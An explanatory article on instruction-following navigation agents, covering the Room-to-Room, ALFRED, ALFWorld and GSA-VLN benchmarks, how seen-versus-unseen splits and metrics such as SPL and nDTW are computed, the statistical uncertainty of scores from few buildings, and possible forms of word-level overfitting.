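# Generalisation to unseen environments and word-level overfitting in instruction-following agents

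## What is an instruction-following agent, and how is it trained?

An instruction-following agent is a system that carries out instructions given in ordinary language by acting step by step in an environment. The environment may be a scanned building, an area of a city, a simulated room or a world that exists only as text. Much of the research is on navigation. For example, a person writes "go down the stairs and stop by the piano", and the agent has to find the piano from what its camera shows. Researchers train these agents in a fixed set of environments, and the agents usually do worse in new ones.

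Word-level overfitting is one proposed reason why instruction-following agents perform worse in new buildings. An agent that overfits in this way makes little use of the instruction as a whole and relies on associations between single words and particular actions or appearances, which hold in the training buildings but fail elsewhere. If this explanation is right, an agent that takes in how the words of a sentence depend on each other should lose less performance in a new building. Judging the explanation requires knowing what these agents receive as input, what their training encourages, and what the published scores measure.

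### The Room-to-Room task

Much of the evidence comes from the Room-to-Room benchmark and its descendants. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room, which tests whether an agent can follow written directions through photographs of real buildings. Its simulator uses Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramic images from 90 buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. The camera positions, or viewpoints, are about 2.25 metres apart. Each building has a graph that links two viewpoints if a robot could move between them, and a viewpoint has about four neighbours on average.

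An episode begins when the simulator places the agent at a viewpoint, facing some direction, and gives it an instruction. One instruction in the dataset begins "Go up the stairs and turn right", takes the agent past a bathroom, and ends "stop next to the bed". In the version of the task that became common, the agent sees the whole panorama around it, divided into 36 views (12 headings at 3 camera elevations), and chooses a neighbouring viewpoint. The simulator immediately moves the agent there and shows it the new panorama. To follow the example instruction, the agent should choose the neighbour further up the stairs, then the one to the right once it reaches the top. It has no map and no picture of the bed. The agent keeps choosing viewpoints until it selects a stop action, and the episode succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal.

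To make the data, Anderson and colleagues sampled pairs of start and goal viewpoints, mostly in different rooms, and computed the shortest path between them. They discarded paths shorter than 5 metres and paths with fewer than four or more than six moves, which left 7,189 paths with an average length of 10 metres. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then watched each path in a 3D viewer and wrote directions for a "smart robot". The researchers told them that the robot only had to reach the goal, not follow the exact path. Over 400 workers produced 21,567 instructions in about 1,600 hours, three per path, with an average length of 29 words.

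The vocabulary is small, with about 3,100 different words. Only some 1,200 of these occur five times or more, and the first agent ignored the rest. The buildings are also a narrow sample. Anderson and colleagues observed that most of the living spaces are very clean and tidy, often luxurious, and nearly empty of people. They set aside 29 of the 90 buildings for validation and testing, so an agent has to learn what a piano looks like from the pianos in the other 61.

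### The encoder-decoder agent

The early agents treat navigation rather like machine translation. An encoder turns the instruction into vectors, and a decoder uses them to choose actions one at a time. In the first version, the agent saw only what was in front of it and could turn left or right, look up or down, go forward, or stop. *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Fried, Hu and colleagues, 2018) instead gave the agent a panoramic view and let it choose among neighbouring viewpoints. That change alone raised the success rate in unseen buildings from 19.9% to 31.2%. The formulas below come from *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments* (Tan, Yu and Bansal, 2019), whose basic agent closely resembles that of Fried and colleagues.

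The encoder first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. A recurrent network, here a long short-term memory network (LSTM), then processes the embeddings one at a time in both directions, keeping a memory of those already processed. It produces a vector $u_j$ for the $j$-th word that also depends on the surrounding words. "Right" in "turn right" can therefore receive a different vector from "right" in "the door on the right", but the network has to learn the difference from its training data. A tree-based encoder instead combines words along a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on, such as "right" to "turn".

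The agent processes images with a ResNet, a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs, whose weights are usually left unchanged. The ResNet turns each of the 36 views into a feature vector, and the agent appends four numbers for the direction of the view (the sine and cosine of its heading and elevation). At step $t$, the agent builds a vector $g_{t,k}$ for each neighbouring viewpoint $k$ in the same way.

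The decoder is a second LSTM. At each step it weighs the 36 views against its memory, adds them up into a single visual vector, and combines this with the previous action to produce a new state $h_t$. It then decides which words matter now:

$$\beta_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(u_j^{\top}W_U h_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\exp(u_i^{\top}W_U h_t)},\qquad \tilde{u}_t=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\beta_{t,j}\,u_j$$

Here $L$ is the number of words in the instruction, $W_U$ is a matrix of learned weights, and the number $u_j^{\top}W_U h_t$ is the relevance of word $j$ at step $t$. The division turns these numbers into shares $\beta_{t,j}$ that sum to 1. The output of this attention mechanism, $\tilde{u}_t$, is an average of the word vectors in which the relevant words count most. At the foot of the stairs, a well-trained agent should give "up" and "stairs" large shares and "bed" a small one.

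From the attended words and the decoder state the agent computes a probability for each possible move:

$$\tilde{h}_t=\tanh\left(W[\tilde{u}_t;h_t]\right),\qquad p_t(k)=\frac{\exp(g_{t,k}^{\top}W_G\tilde{h}_t)}{\sum_{m}\exp(g_{t,m}^{\top}W_G\tilde{h}_t)}$$

The brackets join the two vectors end to end, $W$ and $W_G$ are also matrices of learned weights, and $\tanh$ maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. The vector $\tilde{h}_t$ combines what the agent has seen with the words it is attending to. The score $g_{t,k}^{\top}W_G\tilde{h}_t$ measures how well viewpoint $k$ fits, $p_t(k)$ is the probability of moving there, and the sum over $m$ covers all available moves, including stop. Fried and colleagues represent stop by a vector of zeros, so its score is always zero, and stopping is the most likely choice only when every neighbouring viewpoint scores below zero.

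Under these formulas, the agent can ignore most of the instruction. The attention step outputs a single weighted average of the word vectors, so if nearly all the weight falls on one word, the output is nearly that word's vector. Whether the agent uses more than that one word depends on its training.

### Training

In imitation learning, a teacher supplies the correct move at every step, which is the next viewpoint on the shortest path to the goal. Training adjusts the weights to lower the sum of $-\log p_t(a_t^{*})$ over the steps, where $p_t(a_t^{*})$ is the probability the agent assigns to the teacher's move $a_t^{*}$. Under teacher forcing, the agent always takes the teacher's move during training, so it never leaves the shortest path and gets no practice in recovering from mistakes. Under student forcing, the agent samples a move from its own probabilities, and the teacher then supplies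 the next move on the shortest path to the goal from wherever the agent is. Anderson and colleagues found that student forcing took longer to train but worked better.

Tan and colleagues added reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out moves and learns from a numerical reward. It receives +3 for stopping within 3 metres of the goal and −3 for stopping anywhere else, and at each earlier step it receives the change in its distance to the goal. They added this because the shortest route may not be the one the instruction describes. That is a fair criticism of imitation, but the reward does not obviously address it, because it also depends only on distance to the goal. An agent that ignores half the instruction still receives the full +3 if it stops at the right bed.

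### How researchers score an agent

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent itself decides to stop within 3 metres of the goal, measured along the walkable route. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommendations from a working group on navigation research, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued that an agent that reaches the goal by chance has not shown that it recognised it. Recognising the goal is still hard. In *AlphaNav*, Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) report that one of their trained models succeeded in 53.6% of episodes in unseen buildings, and in 72.5% when an oracle decided when it should stop.

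Success rate takes no account of detours. The working group therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL}=\frac{S_1e_1+S_2e_2+\dots+S_Ne_N}{N},\qquad e_i=\min\left(1,\frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. The efficiency $e_i$ is thus 1 for a shortest path and 0.5 for a path twice as long. Suppose an agent attempts four episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 metres. It fails in one and succeeds in the others after walking 10, 12.5 and 20 metres. Its success rate is 3/4, or 75%, and its SPL is (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.575.

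Neither number shows whether the agent went the way the instruction described. Jain, Magalhães and colleagues (2019), in *Stay on the Path*, point out that an agent can ignore the language, reach the goal and still receive a perfect SPL. They also built a harder dataset, Room-for-Room, by joining Room-to-Room paths in pairs, so that the route described is often no longer the shortest one. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, then proposed a score for the whole path, normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW):

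$$\text{nDTW}(R,Q)=\exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\,d_{th}}\right)$$

$R$ is the reference path, a list of $|R|$ points, $Q$ is the agent's path, and $d_{th}$ is the success threshold of 3 metres. $\text{DTW}(R,Q)$ is the smallest total distance between paired points, over all ways of pairing up the points of the two paths that keep both in order and match first with first and last with last. A perfect match scores 1. If the reference has six points and the best pairing gives six pairs, each with its points 1 metre apart, the score is $\exp(-6/18)$, about 0.72. If the points in each pair are 3 metres apart, the score falls to about 0.37.

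Ilharco and colleagues checked nDTW against nine human raters, who ranked simulated paths by how well a robot had kept to a given route. nDTW matched the human ranking better than distance from the goal did in 254 sets of paths, and worse in 9. However, even random paths can score fairly high on nDTW. Random walks in unseen Room-to-Room buildings scored 27.9%, with a success rate of only 5.1%.

Trained agents can also have similar success rates but differ in how closely they follow their instructions. On Room-for-Room, Ilharco and colleagues compared a reward for getting closer to the goal with a reward for gains in nDTW. Success rates in unseen buildings were nearly the same (28.7% and 28.5%), but nDTW was 26.9% with the first reward and 30.4% with the second. The seen-unseen gap that can be computed from most papers is in success rate, so it measures a difference in reaching the goal and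 can miss a difference in how closely two agents follow their instructions.

### Agents built on pretrained models

Many agents from 2025 and 2026 have a different design. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from small models that select a move from a list to large pretrained vision-language models that generate it. In *FutureNav* (2026), the instruction and the camera frames form one sequence of tokens, the units that a language model processes, and the model writes the next action as text. In *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a nine-billion-parameter model takes the instruction and eight frames of the video so far and outputs four actions at a time. Other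 designs split the work between two models. In *NaVILA* (2024), the vision-language model issues short movement commands in words and a second network moves the robot's legs, while *ABot-N1* (2026) pairs a slow reasoning model with a fast action policy. These agents mostly work in continuous space, often with a single forward camera. On the continuous version of Room-to-Room, they advance 0.25 metres or turn 15 degrees at a time, whereas the older agents jumped between viewpoints. Imitation learning is still used. Karim and colleagues first train the agent on reference routes and then correct it in the places where its own errors take it, much as student forcing does, except that their corrections lead back to the instructed route rather than along a new shortest path. Pretraining is probably the change that matters most for word-level overfitting. The first Room-to-Room agent's word embeddings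 started as random numbers and were learned from 14,025 training instructions, whereas a pretrained model's training data already included "piano" in a great many sentences and pictures before navigation training began.

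## What does a seen-versus-unseen split measure?

A seen-versus-unseen split tests a trained agent in buildings that occur in its training data and in buildings that do not. If the two sets of instructions are otherwise about equally hard, the difference in success rate shows how much the agent depends on knowing the building. Word-level overfitting is supposed to explain this difference, which is called the seen-unseen gap. The gap is a rough measure because it depends on how long the agent trained and which few buildings the researchers held back.

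### The Room-to-Room splits

Anderson and colleagues divided the 29 buildings they had set aside into 11 for validation (the tests researchers run while developing an agent) and 18 for the final test. They also held back 1,020 of the instructions for the 61 training buildings as a second validation set, called validation seen.

| Split | Buildings | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 61 | 14,025 |
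| Validation seen | from the same 61 | 1,020 |
| Validation unseen | 11 others | 2,349 |
| Test | 18 others | 4,173 |

The goals of the test instructions are secret, so researchers have to submit their agent's paths to an evaluation server to get a score.

In the validation-seen split, "seen" means only that the agent has trained in the same building. The instructions are new to the agent, and so are the routes, because no path recurs across the splits (*Which way is 'right'?*, 2023). The places along those routes are mostly familiar, however. Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, plotted the paths in one training building and found that nearly all viewpoints on its validation-seen paths also lie on training paths.

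The first Room-to-Room agent succeeded in 38.6% of validation-seen episodes and 21.8% of validation-unseen ones. Anderson and colleagues called this gap the most surprising part of their results. They also tested a random agent, which turns to a random heading and moves forward five times. It succeeded in 15.9% of seen and 16.3% of unseen episodes, so the routes in the 11 new buildings were probably not much harder in themselves. The trained agent beat the random one by 22.7 points in seen buildings but by only 5.5 points in unseen ones, so little of the training carried over.

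On the test set, the trained agent reached 20.4%. People who tried a third of the same instructions in the simulator reached 86.4%, so most of the instructions are clear enough to follow. The agent's test score is not strictly comparable with its 21.8% on validation, because Anderson and colleagues trained the test version on the validation data too. The test buildings also seem slightly harder, as the random agent reached only 13.2% there.

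Anderson and colleagues also plotted performance over the course of training. Success in unseen buildings soon stopped improving, while success in the training buildings kept rising, even with dropout and weight decay, two standard methods against overfitting. They suggested that the agent's visual groundings, its links between words and what it sees, may be specific to the training buildings. The curves are compatible with that explanation, but an agent that memorised floor plans could produce the same pattern. Because the gap between seen and unseen success grows with training, two researchers who train the same agent for different lengths of time will report different gaps.

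### Most of the fall happens inside the training buildings

Most papers report success only on the two validation sets. Zhang and colleagues also report it on the training data for their baseline, a panoramic agent trained by imitation learning alone. The agent succeeded in 88.3% of training episodes, 56.1% of validation-seen episodes and 47.5% of validation-unseen episodes. Of the 40.8-point drop from training to validation-unseen, 32.2 points (79%) separate the training and validation-seen episodes, which both take place in the training buildings, and the other 8.6 points are the seen-unseen gap.

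The 32.2 points have at least two possible causes, which these splits cannot separate. A validation-seen episode has both a new path and a new instruction, so the agent may fail because it memorised the training routes or because it cannot handle the new wording. Room-to-Room has three instructions per path, so researchers could withhold one for each training path and test the agent on a known route with a new description. The standard splits do not include this test. Zhang and colleagues did re-split the training buildings to compare known and unknown parts of the same building, which is relevant to whether vision or language causes the drop.

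The seen-unseen gap can therefore reveal only some word-level overfitting. Suppose an agent has learned to turn left at the word "piano" because that was right on most training routes that mention one. It will fail on a new route in the same house if the piano is on the right. This failure lowers the validation-seen score, so it does not widen the gap. Suppose instead that the agent has learned to link "piano" with the black grand piano in that house. It may then do well on every new route there and fail only in a building with a brown upright, which would widen the gap.

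### The gap on its own can mislead

Zhang and colleagues collected the published results of agents from 2018 and 2019. The table below lists most of them and adds the ratio of the two success rates. Fried and colleagues developed the Speaker-Follower agent, and Tan and colleagues developed EnvDrop. Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching combines imitation with reinforcement learning. The self-monitoring agent estimates how much of the instruction it has completed, and the regretful agent uses such an estimate to decide when to turn back. The Bayesian tracker continually updates probabilities for where the described route leads.

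| Agent | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Gap (points) | Unseen ÷ seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Room-to-Room agent | 38.6 | 21.8 | 16.8 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian tracker | 31 | 31 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Speaker-Follower | 66.4 | 35.5 | 30.9 | 0.53 |
| Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching | 66.7 | 42.8 | 23.9 | 0.64 |
| Self-monitoring agent | 67 | 45 | 22 | 0.67 |
| Baseline of Zhang and colleagues | 56.1 | 47.5 | 8.6 | 0.85 |
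| Regretful agent | 69 | 50 | 19 | 0.72 |
| EnvDrop | 62.1 | 52.2 | 9.9 | 0.84 |

An agent can have a small gap because it does poorly in both seen and unseen buildings. The Bayesian tracker has no gap, but it succeeds less often in new buildings than Speaker-Follower, which has the largest gap in the table (31% against 35.5%). Zhang and colleagues themselves remark on the tracker's low unseen result. A better training method can also widen the gap. When Anderson and colleagues switched from teacher forcing to student forcing, success rose from 27.1% to 38.6% in seen buildings and from 19.6% to 21.8% in unseen ones, so the gap more than doubled, from 7.5 to 16.8 points.

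The ratio of unseen to seen success corrects for some of this. Speaker-Follower's gap is nearly twice that of the first agent, but both keep a little over half of their success rate in new buildings. The gap and the ratio rank the first agent and the regretful agent in opposite orders. The regretful agent has a larger gap, at 19 points compared with 16.8, but also a higher ratio, at 0.72 compared with 0.56.

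At very low success rates, the gap can hide an almost complete failure. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms. Its best agent completed 4.0% of test tasks in seen rooms and 0.4% in unseen ones. The gap is only 3.6 points, but the success rate fell by nine tenths. The ratio between the rates is imprecise, since 0.4% of 1,529 test instructions is about six successes. It also gives the Bayesian tracker a perfect score, so it cannot replace the two rates. The unseen rate estimates how often the agent will work in a new building, and the seen rate helps show whether a small gap reflects good generalisation or a weak agent.

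### How certain is a score from 11 buildings?

Suppose an agent succeeds in 49% of the 2,349 validation-unseen episodes. If the episodes were independent, the standard error of this rate, its typical distance from the rate in all similar buildings, would be

$$\text{SE}_{\text{naive}}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.49\times 0.51}{2349}}\approx 0.010$$

or about 1.0 percentage point. A 95% confidence interval would run from 47% to 51%.

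The episodes are not independent. They come from only 11 buildings, and each path appears three times with different instructions. If a building has a confusing floor plan, or a kind of furniture that the agent has never met, many of its episodes will fail together. A standard correction for such clusters is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\text{SE}_{\text{naive}}\times\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of episodes per building, on average 2,349/11 ≈ 214. The within-building correlation $\rho$ measures how similar outcomes are within a building. It is 0 if knowing the building doesn't help predict the outcome, and 1 if all episodes in a building succeed or fail together.

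Anderson and colleagues do not report results for individual buildings, so any value of $\rho$ is an assumption. If $\rho$ were 0.05, for example, the agent's true success rate would vary between buildings with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so 38% in one building and 60% in another would be unremarkable. The correction factor would then be $\sqrt{1+213\times0.05}\approx3.4$, raising the standard error from 1.0 to 3.5 points. With only 11 groups, the multiplier is 2.23 instead of 1.96, which gives a 95% interval from about 41% to 57%. If $\rho$ were only 0.01, the standard error would be 1.8 points, still nearly twice the uncorrected figure.

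The formula also assumes that every building contributes the same number of episodes, but *General Scene Adaptation for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Hong, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evaluation buildings of Room-to-Room have between 6 and 100 paths each. This increases the uncertainty because a few buildings with many paths dominate the average. Under the illustrative assumption, collecting ten times as many instructions for the same 11 buildings would lower the standard error only from 3.5 to 3.4 points. Lowering it to 1 point would take about 136 buildings.

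If we apply the same assumption to both validation sets, the 8.6-point gap of Zhang and colleagues' baseline has a standard error of about 4.1 points, so it is barely two standard errors from zero. The first agent's 16.8-point gap would still be clearly above zero. All the agents in the table were tested in the same 11 unseen buildings. If these happen to be hard for trained agents, every agent will show a gap, so the fact that nearly all of them do worse there adds little evidence of a real drop. ALFRED is better evidence because its rooms are unrelated to Matterport3D.

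Language model evaluations face a similar problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such evaluations, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. Its clusters are repeated answers to one question, so the figure cannot be transferred to buildings, but it shows that a factor of 3.4 is plausible. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions together with all their paraphrases, and a navigation study would resample buildings together with all their episodes.

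### Comparing two agents

Most papers are written to show that a new agent beats an old one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per agent. Correcting for $\rho=0.05$ raises this to roughly 4,100 episodes in clusters of this size, more than the whole validation-unseen set. Two agents that attempt the same episodes need a separate calculation, so these figures don't apply to them.

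If a building is hard for both agents, it lowers both scores and largely cancels out in the difference. The error bars of the separate scores are calculated without this cancellation, so two agents can have widely overlapping intervals even though one is reliably better. Miller explained the advantage of such paired comparisons for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that one error bar per model is generally not enough to compare models.

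Suppose agent A succeeds in 49% of the 2,349 episodes and agent B in 52%. Treated as separate samples, and ignoring buildings for the moment, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 1.5 points. Now suppose that only B succeeds in 9% of the episodes and only A in 6%, while in the other 85% both succeed or both fail. With these shares written as $b$ and $a$, the paired standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(b-a)^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.15-0.0009}{2349}}\approx0.008$$

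or 0.8 points, about half as large.

Even with pairing, having few buildings is still a problem, because B's advantage may vary between buildings. A simple check is to compute the difference between the agents in each building and see how much the 11 differences vary. If their standard deviation is 4 points, the average difference has a standard error of $4/\sqrt{11}\approx1.2$ points. If it is 10 points, because B is much better in two buildings and no better elsewhere, the standard error is 3.0 points, and a 3-point lead is weak evidence that B is better. This check requires the outcome of every episode for both agents, so two published success rates are not enough to judge a claim that a parser or another component improves an agent by 2 or 3 points in unseen buildings.

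### ALFRED and the choice of a model

ALFRED has even fewer unseen environments. Its tasks take place in 120 simulated rooms, 30 each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. A goal such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker" comes with step-by-step directions, and the agent must handle objects as well as navigate. The training set uses 108 of the rooms. The seen sets have new demonstrations and new instructions in those rooms, much as in Room-to-Room. The unseen validation set has 821 instructions in 4 other rooms, and the unseen test set has 1,529 instructions in the remaining 8. Unseen rooms also contain new versions of familiar objects, so the layout and the look of the objects change together.

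The drop varied widely between parts of a task. When Shridhar and colleagues let their best agent start each step from the correct position, its score for reaching a location (weighted by path length) fell from 51% in seen rooms to 22% in unseen ones. Its score for heating an object rose slightly, from 85% to 89%, which they attribute to microwaves looking much the same in every kitchen. People completed 91% of a sample of tasks in the unseen test rooms, so unclear instructions do not explain the drop.

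ALFRED ranks agents by success on the unseen test set because models tend to memorise the seen rooms, as *One Step at a Time* (2022) notes. During development, though, researchers choose between versions of an agent by their validation scores, which can mislead them. In *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) used the validation sets to choose their agent's architecture, number of layers and length of training. The chosen agent reached 13.8% on unseen validation, ahead of an earlier agent called ABP with 12.55%, but only 8.57% on the unseen test set, where ABP reached 15.43%.

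Kim and colleagues suspect that design choices can overfit to one set of unseen rooms, even though the agent never trains in them. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the 1.25-point lead could have been chance. It amounts to about ten episodes out of 821, and they found that the same model varied by 3% when they trained it from different random starting points. Their agent's score also fell between validation and test in *seen* rooms, from 40.9% to 35.42%, which new rooms cannot explain.

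The same risk exists in Room-to-Room, where researchers have compared agents in the same 11 buildings since the benchmark appeared. *VISTAv2* (2025) and *SpaceVLN* (2026) still report results in these buildings, using the 1,839 unseen validation episodes of the continuous version. Designers have had years of published scores from which to learn which designs do well there, even if their own agent has never been in the buildings.

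The label "seen" can lose its meaning when an agent uses a pretrained model. *AtomTree* (2026) reports results on all four ALFRED evaluation sets for an agent that prompts a general language model and does no training on ALFRED demonstrations, so no ALFRED room is a training room for it. If such an agent still does better in the "seen" rooms, those rooms are probably easier. Agents without ALFRED training could therefore be used to check whether the seen and unseen rooms are equally difficult, much like the random agent in Room-to-Room.

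### ALFWorld repeats whole tasks

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns six of ALFRED's seven task types into text games. The agent reads a description of the room and types commands, and researchers can then test it in the matching visual room. ALFWorld has 3,553 training tasks, 140 seen tasks and 134 unseen tasks.

A seen task in ALFWorld is closer to the training data than one in Room-to-Room. It repeats a combination of task type, object, destination and room from training, and changes only where the objects are, how many there are and what they look like. In the standard setting, the goal sentence also comes from a fixed set of templates, so the wording may be familiar too. An unseen task is a new combination in a new room. The gap between seen and unseen performance in ALFWorld therefore includes the effects of both a new task and a new room, so it is not directly comparable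 to the gap in Room-to-Room.

The gap can be negative. An agent trained only in the text games completed 27.1% of seen and 34.3% of unseen tasks in the visual rooms, with the help of perfect object recognition and movement. An agent trained in the visual rooms showed the usual pattern, with 33.6% seen and 23.1% unseen. Shridhar and colleagues conclude that training in text generalises better, and the contrast between the two agents points that way. The negative gap itself is weak evidence. With so few tasks, a 7.2-point difference has a naive standard error of about 5.6 points. The mix of tasks also differs, with 35 simple pick-and-place tasks in the seen set and 24 in the unseen one. Each published figure is the peak for its own set, so the seen and unseen scores may come from different moments in training.

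### General Scene Adaptation also varies the wording

The unseen buildings of Room-to-Room are mostly houses, like the training buildings, and their instructions have the same plain style. Hong and colleagues built General Scene Adaptation (GSA-VLN) to vary both building type and instruction style. Agents still train on the 61 Room-to-Room buildings, and the 150 evaluation buildings are all meant to be unseen. Half are residential, and half are other places such as cinemas and shops. There is no seen evaluation set, so the main contrast is between familiar and unfamiliar *kinds* of building.

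Each building has 600 paths, and an agent may remember what it saw on earlier ones, so an unseen building gradually becomes familiar. DUET, a 2022 agent that maps each building as it goes, normally starts every episode with an empty map and succeeded in 57.7% of episodes in residential test buildings. Hong and colleagues adapted its training and let it keep the map between episodes, which raised its success rate to 69.3%. Another agent, ScaleVLN, reached 79% without this memory, but its training data had included the supposedly unseen evaluation buildings from the larger of the two source collections.

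One model writes an instruction describing each path, and GPT-4 corrects those that a navigation agent could not follow. These are the "Basic" style instructions. A language model then rewrites some of them in "Scene" style, as a typical user of the building might speak, or in "User" style, as a child or one of four television characters would. One User instruction calls the kitchen "the culinary zone". *Towards Open Environments and Instructions* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate such instructions back into Basic style for the agent.

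On the test sets, DUET succeeded in 58% of episodes with Basic instructions in residential buildings, 48% with Basic instructions in other buildings, and 40% with Scene instructions in other buildings. The 10-point drop between the first two seems to come from unfamiliar buildings. The further 8-point drop mixes the effect of wording with that of location, because the building counts of the ten validation and test sets add up to exactly 150, so each set must have its own buildings. A fairer comparison comes from the validation sets, where Hong and colleagues tested DUET on the same paths before and after rewriting the instructions. Scene style lowered success from 42.8% to 39.3%. User style lowered it from 59.1% to 55.6% in residential buildings and from 46.4% to 44.1% in others. New wording alone therefore lowered success by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

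Some of that drop may come from errors in the rewriting. Hong and colleagues asked 15 people to judge 20 instructions, and they rated 80.0% of Basic instructions as accurate descriptions of the path, compared with 76.6% of Scene and 83.3% of User instructions. Errors could therefore explain part of the drop for Scene style, but probably not the drop for User style.

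## What is word-level overfitting, and how could it arise?

The phrase comes from *Improving Cross-Modal Alignment in Vision Language Navigation via Syntactic Information* (Li, Tan and Bansal, 2021), which describes an agent that uses the dependency parse of each instruction. In the introduction, Li and colleagues wrote that syntax helps the agent avoid "word-level shallow overfitting" and so generalise better to unseen buildings. They did not define the term or measure it directly. Their evidence is a higher success rate in new buildings, which could have other causes, and one example of attention weights. In that example, the instruction describes a route past some shelves, out of a garage and to the opening of a wine cellar. The baseline agent attended to the same phrases, such as "past the shelves" and "wine cellar", along the whole route, while the agent with the parse shifted its attention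 from one phrase to the next as it moved.

Word-level overfitting can mean at least three things. A word may trigger a habitual action regardless of the scene. The agent may associate a word with the way an object looks in one building. Or it may attend to only a few salient words and ignore how phrases combine and their order. An agent can have all of these faults at once, but they have different causes, and a dependency parse would help with some more than others.

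### Habitual actions

Always responding to a word with the same action is harmful only if the right action depends on the scene. An agent that turns left whenever it reads "turn left" is nearly always correct, but one that turns left at every mention of a piano can turn the wrong way when the piano is elsewhere.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models, which are pretrained models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. In simulated tabletop tasks with a robot arm, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

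A robot arm could return to a location from training because of the words in the instruction or because the scene looks familiar. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Three models still moved the arm to the location used in the scene's original task, so the instruction hardly affected them. The other three mostly moved it to where the newly named object had been in training. Only these three show word-level overfitting, because the object's name triggers the movement to its old location.

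In π0.5, the habit competes with a working link between the word and the image. The part of the model that produces actions can use the instruction directly, or through parts of the image that the model has already matched with the object's name. By a stricter count, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. That number fell to zero when Zhang and colleagues blocked the route through the image, and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route instead. With the objects in their training positions, the arm reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked, so a test in familiar scenes would not have revealed the habit.

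Navigation agents can also have habits that do not depend on any particular word. In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) cut routes short, added a command such as "Turn right and walk forward", and recorded how the next move of an agent called HAMT changed. HAMT shifted strongly towards the named direction, and its average probability of stopping fell from about 65% to 19%. Its response to named objects and rooms was only modest. HAMT also gave some probability to going forward whatever the command, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the training routes, in which 34% of moves changed the heading by less than 15 degrees.

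### Links to one building's objects

*Are You Looking?* (Hu, Fried and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the second kind of fault with a hypothetical example. An agent trained on the instruction "go down the staircase" may link "staircase" to the particular staircase in one training building, and then fail to recognise staircases that look different or have different surroundings. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen.

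Suppose that all the staircases in the agent's training buildings are made of dark wood, and that when the agent attends to "stairs", visible steps add 0.4 to a view's score and dark wood adds 0.9.

| View | From steps | From dark wood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs in a training building | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Stone stairs in a new house | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wooden door in the new house | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

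In the training buildings the stairs score higher than even a dark wooden door, 1.3 to 0.9, so the agent makes no mistakes. In the new house the stairs score only 0.4, so it picks the door. If these are the only two options, the formula for move probabilities gives the door a probability of $e^{0.9}/(e^{0.9}+e^{0.4})\approx0.62$.

A better agent would give 1.3 to steps and 0 to dark wood. But if the stairs are the only dark wooden option at every training decision, both agents compute the same scores throughout training. Their training loss is therefore identical, so training does not favour the better agent.

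The outcome then depends on how strongly each feature registers in the image vector. In a simple linear model whose weights start at zero, training raises each weight in proportion to its feature's strength. The score multiplies the weight by that strength again, so a feature's contribution grows with the square of its strength. If dark wood registers 1.5 times as strongly as steps, it contributes 1.5² = 2.25 times as much, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.4. A training house with a dark wooden door beside the dark wooden stairs would begin to correct this, because the two options there differ only in the steps.

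### Ignored sentence structure

"Turn right at the piano and walk past the stairs" contains the same words as "turn right at the stairs and walk past the piano", but describes a different route. An agent that only checks which words match what it sees will treat the two alike.

The wine cellar example is only weak evidence of a fault of this kind, because each word's vector also reflects the surrounding words. An agent that attends mainly to "cellar" may still be using "opening to the". Changing the words is a more direct test. *Which way is 'right'?* reports that swapping "left" and "right" hardly affected two agents that rank complete candidate paths, but reduced the success rate of an agent that moves step by step from 62.8% to 46.7%.

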